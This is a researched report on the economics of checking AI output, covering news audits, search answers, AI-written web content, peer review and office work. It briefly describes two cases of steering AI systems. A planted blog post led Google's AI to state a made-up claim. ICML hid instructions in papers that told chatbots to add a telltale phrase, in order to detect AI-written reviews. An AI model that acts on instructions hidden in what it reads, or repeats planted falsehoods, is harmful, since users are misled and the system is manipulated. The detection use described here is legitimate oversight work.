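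The person who signs a tax return is responsible for it, even if software prepared it, and courts have seldom accepted bad software as an excuse. Some companies take on part of the risk. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, promises to pay penalties and interest caused by its calculation errors, so it has a reason to test its arithmetic. The promise doesn't cover a customer who answers a question wrongly after bad advice from a chatbot. In 2024, a Washington Post columnist found that TurboTax's AI assistant gave wrong or unhelpful answers to more than half of 16 test questions. A year later, the best of several general AI models correctly calculated fewer than a third of the returns in TaxCalcBench, a set of simplified American tax returns. Current models are much stronger, but a taxpayer couldn't use either test to determine whether this year's return is right.

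### Prices that no market sets

A listed share has a new price every few seconds. Private companies and the loans made to them may go years without a sale, so the manager of a fund that owns them has to estimate their value, often once a quarter. To do this, the manager picks similar companies, forecasts profits and chooses a discount rate. AI can draft all of this, but there is little public evidence on how many managers use it this way or how closely they read its drafts.

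Fund managers often have a reason to prefer a high valuation. If a fund charges 1.5 percent a year on the value of its assets, overvaluing $1 billion of assets by 10 percent brings in an extra $1.5 million a year in fees. An AI error that undervalued the assets would probably get more attention than one that overvalued them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed private valuations in 2025 and found that firms had recognized the conflict over fees but had only partly identified and recorded other conflicts.

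Many private funds have a yearly audit, and some hire outside valuers. In 2024, a US appeals court struck down SEC rules that would have made audits compulsory for all private funds run by registered advisers. Even with an audit, a wrong value can go uncorrected for a long time, because two careful valuers may disagree and there is no sale to show which of them is right. In autumn 2025, BlackRock cut its valuation of loans to Renovo Home Partners, an American home-improvement company, from full price to zero within weeks, though nothing suggests that AI was involved. A pension fund that invests in such loans can ask to see the documents behind the valuation. Fund managers are now selling private investments to ordinary savers too, who buy and sell at the value the manager reports.

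## Public information: the evidence of content audits

Unlike a saver who buys into a private fund at the wrong value, most people who read a false news item have paid nothing for it and lose very little. Suppose an AI-written article gets the rules of a new parking scheme wrong and wastes two minutes for each of its 10,000 readers. Together they lose 333 hours, but none of them would spend half an hour checking the article to save two minutes. A reader who did check it and post a correction would mostly be helping other readers.

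The site that published the article has little reason to check it either. If advertising brings in $5 per thousand views, the article earns $50 from 10,000 views whether or not it is true. Having an editor check it for half an hour, at $40 an hour, would use $20 of that. Readers are unlikely to sue over two lost minutes, so the site doesn't pay for the harm to them.

### How well AI assistants answer questions about the news

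The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' answers to news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
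|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Only 20 percent of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including misquotations. The 45 percent figure also counts answers that cited a source that didn't support them, left out context or presented opinion as fact. Gemini raised the average; the other three assistants had significant problems in about 34 percent of their answers. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do.

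Questions with a fixed answer produced fewer problems. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47 percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent in the BBC's own results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research, but no later round seems to have appeared. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

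Newer models did well on a narrower test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right and GPT-5 got 85 percent. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percent on average. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, often because they relied on English sources that gave different details. BBC stories are easy to find online, so the chatbots would probably do worse on stories from a small local paper.

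Chatbots that answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent right when the question contained a subtle false detail, and one accepted the mistake 64 percent of the time, the highest rate. A person who misremembers a story is likely to ask such a question and unlikely to notice that the answer is wrong.

### Search answers that are right but hard to check

Google puts AI answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* describes a test of these answers that the AI startup Oumi did for The New York Times, using 4,326 factual searches. Oumi ran the test in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

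| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the linked pages fully support the answer | 54% | 40% |
| Correct, but the linked pages don't fully support it | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So the answers became more accurate, but readers were less likely to be able to confirm an answer by following its links. In Lijo's model, both changes make checking less worthwhile. Few people seem to check anyway. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

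Google objected that some of the test questions, which OpenAI wrote, have wrong reference answers and that the questions don't resemble real searches. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers. The newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is probably too high, because it appears to apply the 9 percent error rate to all of Google's searches, and many searches produce no AI answer. The linked pages don't support about a third of the claims, and Oumi calls all of these hallucinations. But most of them were in overviews that gave the right answer, and a claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it.

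AI answers can also be easy to manipulate. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google's AI named him the best hot-dog eater in the field. Google said that people wouldn't make most searches of this kind. That may be true, but when a search is rare, there are also few other pages to contradict a false one.

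### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
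| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The first two studies sampled the same public archive, Common Crawl, and used the same AI detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) added a second detector for English pages and corrected for false alarms and missed AI text. These steps probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' figures. Both figures include pages published before ChatGPT's release. Among pages published since then, Pew's share rises to more than a third.

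Most of the growth is on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group of sites and 11.6 percent in the most connected, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union. The least connected sites include those of a Louisville dog walker and a French roofer. Such pages may have few readers, and a dog walker has good reason to check the prices on an AI-written page. In Pew's samples from 2026, AI text was about ten times as common on .com pages as on .gov or .edu pages.

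The spread of AI text hasn't clearly made the web less accurate. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared the AI share of new websites with their rate of false statements. Most Americans they surveyed believed that AI text was bringing more falsehoods, but the researchers found only a weak correlation in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a modest decline in accuracy, and it can't show whether anyone checked the text before publishing it.

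Search engines also filter out some AI-written pages. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near half for five quarters, and suggests this is because publishers learned that such articles do badly in search. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports that most AI-written articles don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. Google has a commercial reason to filter them out, since users could switch to another search engine if its results got bad enough. But it ranks pages without establishing whether each one is true.

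### News sites with no newsroom

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps a list of AI "content farms". It lists sites that publish a lot of AI text without much human oversight, look like ordinary news sites, and don't clearly disclose their use of AI. NewsGuard found 49 largely AI-written news sites in April 2023 (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *The rise of AI-generated news websites*) and had found 1,121 by November 2024 (O’Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*). By March 2026, its list had 3,006 sites in 16 languages (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*).

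The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that NewsGuard's list is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Better searching may explain some of this growth, because NewsGuard now uses an automated detector to find candidates, which its analysts then review. The list is also far from complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports on someone who has identified more than 15,000 such sites in French alone, though perhaps by a looser definition.

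Many of these sites depend on advertising that software places automatically, often without the advertiser knowing where its ads appear. Some advertisers pay to avoid such sites. Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that NewsGuard sells these advertisers its ratings and has offered the same data to AI companies since 2023. The article accuses NewsGuard of rating Chinese propaganda above many American outlets. One difficulty with paying for this kind of check is that people who agree on whether a court case exists can still disagree about which newspapers are reliable. Ratings also cover whole sites, so an advertiser can avoid a content farm without anyone checking its articles.

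Withholding advertising does not stop people who publish for political reasons. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted close US House races before the November midterms. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. AI companies can therefore avoid promoting such sites, but some do so better than others.

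Counts of websites also leave out video. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels with synthetic presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. One video claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

### Who still checks, and who pays them

Newsrooms do most of the paid checking of public information, and many are shrinking. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school reported in 2025 that 136 American newspapers had closed in the past year and that 213 counties had no local news source. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, mostly at small local outlets and rarely with disclosure.

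In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write it for a company that sells ready-made supplements to newspapers. The freelancer, the supplier and the newspaper could each have found the errors by searching for the titles, but readers found them first. Like the lawyers who signed the Delaware brief, each may have assumed that someone else had checked.

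Independent fact-checkers have lost some of their most important customers. Meta began paying them to review Facebook posts in 2016 and became the largest source of income for many groups. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the program in the United States, though it initially kept it elsewhere. Google stopped highlighting fact-checks in its search results that year, and the British charity Full Fact said it had lost its funding from Google, worth more than £1 million the year before. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide in 2025, about 2 percent fewer than in 2024. The count may understate the damage, because a group that loses half its staff still counts as one project.

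Meta replaced the American program with a system of crowd-written notes like the one on X. Volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to control which notes appear. In a 2025 study, Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cut further reposts by 46 percent. But most posts never get one. More than 90 percent of the 1.76 million notes that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined never reached the public. Volunteers' submissions also fell by about half between January and May 2025, according to NBC News.

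X began letting AI programs write notes in July 2025, with people still rating them. AI could make up for the lost submissions, but raters would then have more notes to judge. Crowd notes also rely partly on paid work, since some cite professional fact-checkers or newspapers. If those organizations close, volunteers will have fewer sources to cite.

Wikipedia's editors are unpaid too, while donations cover most of the cost of its servers and staff. The number of people who edit the English version at least five times a month peaked in 2007 and has stayed near 40,000 for much of the past decade. A 2024 study by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff flagged about 5 percent of new English articles as AI-generated. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete unreviewed AI articles with telltale signs such as invented references. The rule resembles an open-source maintainer's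 right to close a pull request unread, and saves editors from disproving every sentence.

AI answers may make it harder for Wikipedia to recruit editors. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human visits had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and blamed AI summaries and social media. People who read information from Wikipedia in a chatbot don't see the "edit" button or the appeal for donations.

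### Research papers and unpaid reviewers

Academic journals have long relied on unpaid reviewers. Aczel and colleagues estimated in 2021 that researchers spend more than 100 million hours a year reviewing one another's papers. Reviewers get little credit, but they need others to review their own papers. This exchange works as long as writing a plausible paper takes much more effort than reviewing one. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* argues that the effort of writing used to filter out many bad papers, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easy to check.

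The number of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from about 9,500 in 2020 to about 21,600 in 2025. The field was growing anyway, so AI writing tools can explain only part of the increase. In January 2026, GPTZero, the company that exposed KPMG's report, said it had found more than 100 invented citations in about 50 accepted papers. Those papers are around 1 percent of the papers accepted, but each had passed several reviewers.

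Looking up 40 references in each of 21,600 papers by hand, at one minute per reference, would take 14,400 hours. Conferences could have software do most of it, as lawyers can with court citations, and reject papers with invented references. Finding a flawed experiment is much harder. *Epistemic Infrastructures* cites tests in which automated systems missed far too many serious errors to be useful as a filter. Software can check a formal proof in mathematics, but for other fields the paper proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" that maps each claim to its evidence and assumptions, which would make papers easier to check.

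Reviewers are also doing less of the work themselves. The same paper cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews at a major AI conference. Some of those reviews may be good, but an editor who wanted an AI's opinion could get one in minutes without asking a reviewer. In 2026, ICML, another AI conference, tried to enforce its rules by hiding instructions in papers that told chatbots to include a recognizable phrase in their reviews. It rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by people who had promised not to use AI for reviewing and then did. This gave reviewers a personal reason, beyond duty, to read the papers.

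The paper repository arXiv has instead narrowed what it accepts. Since October 2025, its computer science section has taken survey articles, which summarize other people's research, only after they pass peer review. This reduces the work of arXiv's volunteer moderators but shifts it to journal reviewers, who are also unpaid.

### Where accuracy may still pay

Some readers pay for reliable facts. A Bloomberg terminal, which gives traders prices, company data and news, costs around $30,000 a year. A trader can lose more than that on one wrong number, and would soon notice if the numbers were often wrong. The New York Times has more than 12 million subscribers, though some mainly want the games and recipes. Once subscribers have paid for a fact to be checked, other sites and chatbots can repeat it for free. More people then benefit from the check, but they have less reason to subscribe.

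Licensing deals bring some of that money back. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These payments support newsrooms that check their work, but they generally go to large publishers, and they don't give publishers control over whether the chatbot summarizes their articles correctly. The payments also have to make up for lost readers. According to the EBU and BBC report, the Financial Times's search traffic had fallen by 25 to 30 percent.

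Reputation gives AI companies a reason to use good sources. In *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, Reeves (2026) uses a survey to argue that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the publishers it names. But the publisher may take the blame for the AI's mistake. In BBC research from 2025, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. This shifts part of the harm from the AI company, which could prevent the error, to the publisher, which can't.

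Defamation law can make an AI company pay when its system damages someone's reputation, but plaintiffs have won few clear victories so far. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters had suffered no loss. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with a stronger claim to damage, sued Google, alleging that customers canceled contracts after an AI Overview wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Meta settled a similar case with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025.

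These defamation suits give AI companies a reason to be careful about named people and businesses, but not about facts such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, because getting that number wrong doesn't defame anyone.

Provenance labels record where content came from. Under the C2PA standard, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, a camera or editing program attaches a signed history to a file. This can help a newsroom prove that a photograph is its own, but a genuine photograph can have a false caption. Viewers also see the label only if platforms display it. When The Washington Post uploaded a labeled AI video to eight platforms in 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and only in a description they had to open.

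The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a small legal incentive to check AI-generated text. Since August 2, 2026, they have had to disclose such text when it informs the public on matters of public interest, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that thinks a label would put readers off therefore has a reason to pay an editor to review the text. But the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, so a content farm could name an editor who doesn't read the text, and a regulator would have to find the site before it could ask for proof.

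## How much AI work is done and how much is checked

News articles are public, so researchers can count the AI-written ones and test them for errors. But most AI work stays inside organizations as memos, slides and spreadsheets, so outsiders have to use surveys and AI companies' records to estimate how much there is.

### Who uses AI, and for what

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Each employer counts equally, regardless of size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. He also reports that a presidential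 order has since required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may affect later answers.

Other surveys give higher figures, mostly because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with those from McKinsey, a consulting firm, and Ramp, a company that manages business spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has figures for both businesses and workers.

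| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, October 2026 | AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| UK businesses with 10 or more staff, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| US workers, early 2026 | Generative AI for their job | 43% |
| UK workers, mid-2026 | AI for work or education | 55% |
| Ramp's US customers, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
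| Firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | Active use of AI, according to an executive | 69% |
| Organizations in McKinsey's survey, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September. That appears to be Ramp's figure, which covers only Ramp's customers.

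Workers report more AI use than businesses do, partly because large firms employ so many of them. The ONS also suggests that some employees use AI on their own initiative. An employer that doesn't know about this use can't set rules for checking it.

Finance is well ahead in AI use among the fields where checking matters most. In May 2026, 33.9 percent of US finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all businesses and about 14 percent of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Health care is close to the average. About individual workers, FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve Board Tracks U.S. AI Adoption Rates* reports that 63 percent in finance and 62 percent in professional services, which include law, use generative AI on the job.

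Most of this use is ordinary office work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that workers' most common use of generative AI was writing or editing (85 percent), followed by searching for information (50 percent) and analyzing documents (47 percent). Two-thirds of the firms said they used AI only to help with tasks, not to replace or create any. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, so these figures may not represent the rest.

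Adoption rates are a poor measure of how much work is done with AI. Only 10 percent of the British businesses that use AI told the ONS they use it extensively, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Handing over a whole task

Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with its Claude models by how people work with them. Its *Economic Index* shows that the share in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent between two reports in 2025. Anthropic found that a broader category, "automated" use, then fell to 45 percent in November, while conversations in which the user and Claude worked together rose to 52 percent. Such collaborative conversations made up 53 percent in February 2026, PPC Land reports. Anthropic also found that automated use was more common when businesses connected their own software to Claude,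 though its share there had dropped sharply by February.

How much of a task people delegate to Claude doesn't show how much of the result they check. An analyst who gets a whole brief from one request may compare it with the filings in another window, where Anthropic can't see the comparison. Another may spend an hour asking Claude to improve the wording and never look up a figure.

Large organizations are also handing more work to AI agents. In Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui's *The state of AI in 2026*, the latest McKinsey survey, 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent.

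### What people say about checking

In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey from early 2025, 84 percent of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its output, 67 percent reported a significant amount, and 2 percent reported none. The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology at each business, and that person may not know how other teams, such as sales, use AI.

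Survey results on how much AI output people check are less reassuring. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 27 percent of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before using it. About as many said that employees reviewed a fifth of it or less. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed workers in 47 countries around the end of 2024, and 66 percent of those using AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure doesn't distinguish people who did this once from people who do it daily.

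Checking and fixing AI work uses up part of the time it saves. In a January 2026 report by Workday, a business software company, workers spent nearly 40 percent of the time they saved with AI correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. At that rate, someone who saves five hours a week keeps about three. Workday sells AI tools that it says need less rework. In *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, Gaetano (2026) reports the same problem in accounting.

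Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes an executive assistant who now sets aside time to check AI-drafted itineraries and briefings because she found so many problems in them (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Kansas Press Association, 2026). Feigh adds that checks can feel unproductive when they find nothing.

In a June 2026 survey of 137 software developers in Bangladesh, 89.8 percent said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). Most relied on reading the code. Only 46 percent ran automated tests, and 33 percent had a colleague review it.

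The same developers were less confident about other developers. About 64 percent agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing, and 47 percent had seen code reviews get worse. One admitted sending out unreviewed code because of a deadline. Another had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file.

That last case shows why a survey that counts people can't measure how much of their work is checked. Suppose nine developers each produce 1,000 lines of code and read all of them, while a tenth produces 65,000 and reads none. Then 88 percent of the code is unchecked, even though 90 percent of the developers check theirs.

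### Work that colleagues have to fix

People who receive AI work may report its quality more reliably than those who produce it. In September 2025, researchers from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. Of the 1,150 American office workers they surveyed, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month. These recipients estimated that, on average, about 15 percent of the work they received was workslop.

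Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each incident of workslop. About 40 percent of it came from colleagues at the same level, 18 percent went from employees to their managers, and 16 percent came down from managers or above. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

The recipients had to guess whether AI was involved, and people wrote bad memos before it existed. BetterUp also sells training that it says would help. Even so, the survey covers extra work that producers leave out when they report how much time AI has saved them. But it includes only work that someone recognized as bad, so a polished memo with a wrong figure that nobody noticed would count as good work.

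*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI work to a loan that someone other than the borrower often repays. The comparison works well for errors that spread. If a wrong cost estimate goes from a memo into a budget and then into a five-year plan, someone has to find and correct all three.

### How far to trust the answers

Records of what people do are less flattering than surveys. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and most code changes made by AI agents on GitHub had no recorded review. Neither result directly contradicts Jahan and colleagues, because the developers and projects were different.

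In early 2026, Anthropic examined 9,830 conversations for signs that users were evaluating Claude's answers. When Claude produced a document, a program or something similar, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Some may have checked the work outside the chat, for example by running the program. But the pattern suggests that people question AI less when its work looks finished and they are about to use it.

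It is safest to treat the surveys as an upper limit on checking, because workers know they are supposed to check, and "often verify" can mean anything from running a full set of tests to glancing at the screen. Differences between groups who answer the same question are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Memos, slides and a refunded report

The Australian government got back the final installment of Deloitte's fee for a A$440,000 report after Chris Rudge exposed errors in it. The report examined a computer system that automatically penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book that was outside her field and that he had never heard of. Deloitte's corrected version cited 127 sources instead of 141 and disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The department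 said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

The refund depended on the department publishing the report. Otherwise, Rudge would never have seen the invented book, and the officials who had accepted the report would have had to find the errors themselves and admit they had missed them.

Internal documents rarely get a reader who would gain from finding a mistake. Suppose a manager has an AI write a memo recommending that the company close a warehouse, and sends it to eight colleagues. The warehouse staff would gain most from finding a mistake in the figures, but they don't receive the memo. A colleague who spends half an hour checking it helps the company, but gets little credit and may annoy the manager. Each recipient can also assume that someone else has checked.

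Even if the closure goes badly, the error may stay hidden, because managers can blame fuel prices or a lost customer. Some internal documents do have critical readers. A finance department has reason to question a budget request, and departments competing for the same money may look for flaws in one another's figures. Usually nobody has a similar reason to challenge a background memo or a meeting summary.

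### Estimating the errors that escape

A rough estimate of the errors that people put to use without a check in a given field is

number of AI outputs × share used unchecked × error rate

For office documents in the United States, the first factor can be estimated from the 43 percent of workers, or roughly 70 million people, who use generative AI for their job. The other inputs in the table are assumptions. An "error" is a mistake serious enough to matter to the reader, and each document is assumed to have at most one.

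| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted documents per user per year | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| Total documents per year | 840 million | 1.7 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Share used unchecked | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Share with an error | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Escaped errors per year | 420,000 | 12.6 million | 210 million |

The high estimate is 500 times the low one, so the middle figure is too uncertain to quote as a fact. The least-known factor is the share of documents that people use unchecked. Software companies could count the documents, and an audit of a few hundred would give a usable error rate for one kind of work. To learn how much people check, researchers would have to watch them work or compare drafts with final versions. Comparing drafts could miss some checking, because a person may read a draft carefully and change nothing.

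Multiplying the average error rate by the average share of work left unchecked can also mislead. Suppose half the documents are risky, with errors in 5 percent, and half are routine, with errors in 1 percent. If people skip checking 10 percent of the risky ones and 40 percent of the routine ones, 0.45 percent of all documents are both unchecked and wrong. Multiplying the averages, 3 percent and 25 percent, gives 0.75 percent. If people skip 40 percent of the risky documents, because they are harder to check, and 10 percent of the routine ones, the figure is 1.05 percent.

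The formula also leaves out errors that get past a check. Lijo's nine-minute check misses 17 percent of errors, which would add about 6.4 million to the middle estimate. These are yearly totals, so the number of errors in circulation at any time depends on how long documents stay in use. It is about a quarter of the yearly total if they stay in use for three months on average, and five times the yearly total if they stay in use for five years, as a template or a policy manual might.

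### Where future checkers will come from

Checking a difficult document takes someone who could have written it. Catalini and colleagues worry that automation deprives beginners of the practice they need to become experts. One of them, Wu, calls this the "missing junior loop" in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026). *Human by Design* (2026), from the British standards organization BSI, makes a similar argument about people learning on the job from a mentor.

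Wu cites a 16 percent relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, gives the same figure, but for employment rather than hiring. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. In another 2025 study, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American firms adopting generative AI cut back on junior staff mainly by hiring fewer of them.

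Company surveys show almost no effect of AI on total employment. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 95.7 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau last winter that AI hadn't changed their number of employees, while 2.3 percent reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey also reported no effect over three years. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations through 2024.

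These findings don't rule out a fall in junior jobs. If five of a firm's 100 employees are juniors in exposed occupations, a 16 percent fall in their number is less than one person. The stronger objection is that young people's employment in these jobs began to fall in late 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison within firms partly addresses this, but a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

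Juniors who do get hired may also learn less. In a randomized experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior developers learned to use unfamiliar programming tools. Those with AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Among those with AI help, the ones who asked it for explanations did better. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, almost all the developers said AI had helped them learn, but 64 percent saw weaker problem-solving skills as a problem. Wu recommends apprenticeships in supervised checking, which would give beginners practice they have lost to AI.

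A shortage of experts would develop slowly. If people need ten years to become experts and then work for 25 more, and every group of beginners from 2025 on is 16 percent smaller than those before it, the number of experts wouldn't change until about 2035. It would then fall by about 0.6 percent a year. The time of today's experts is a more immediate limit, since the share of American businesses using AI grew by 42 percent in less than a year without a comparable increase in experienced people to check the work.
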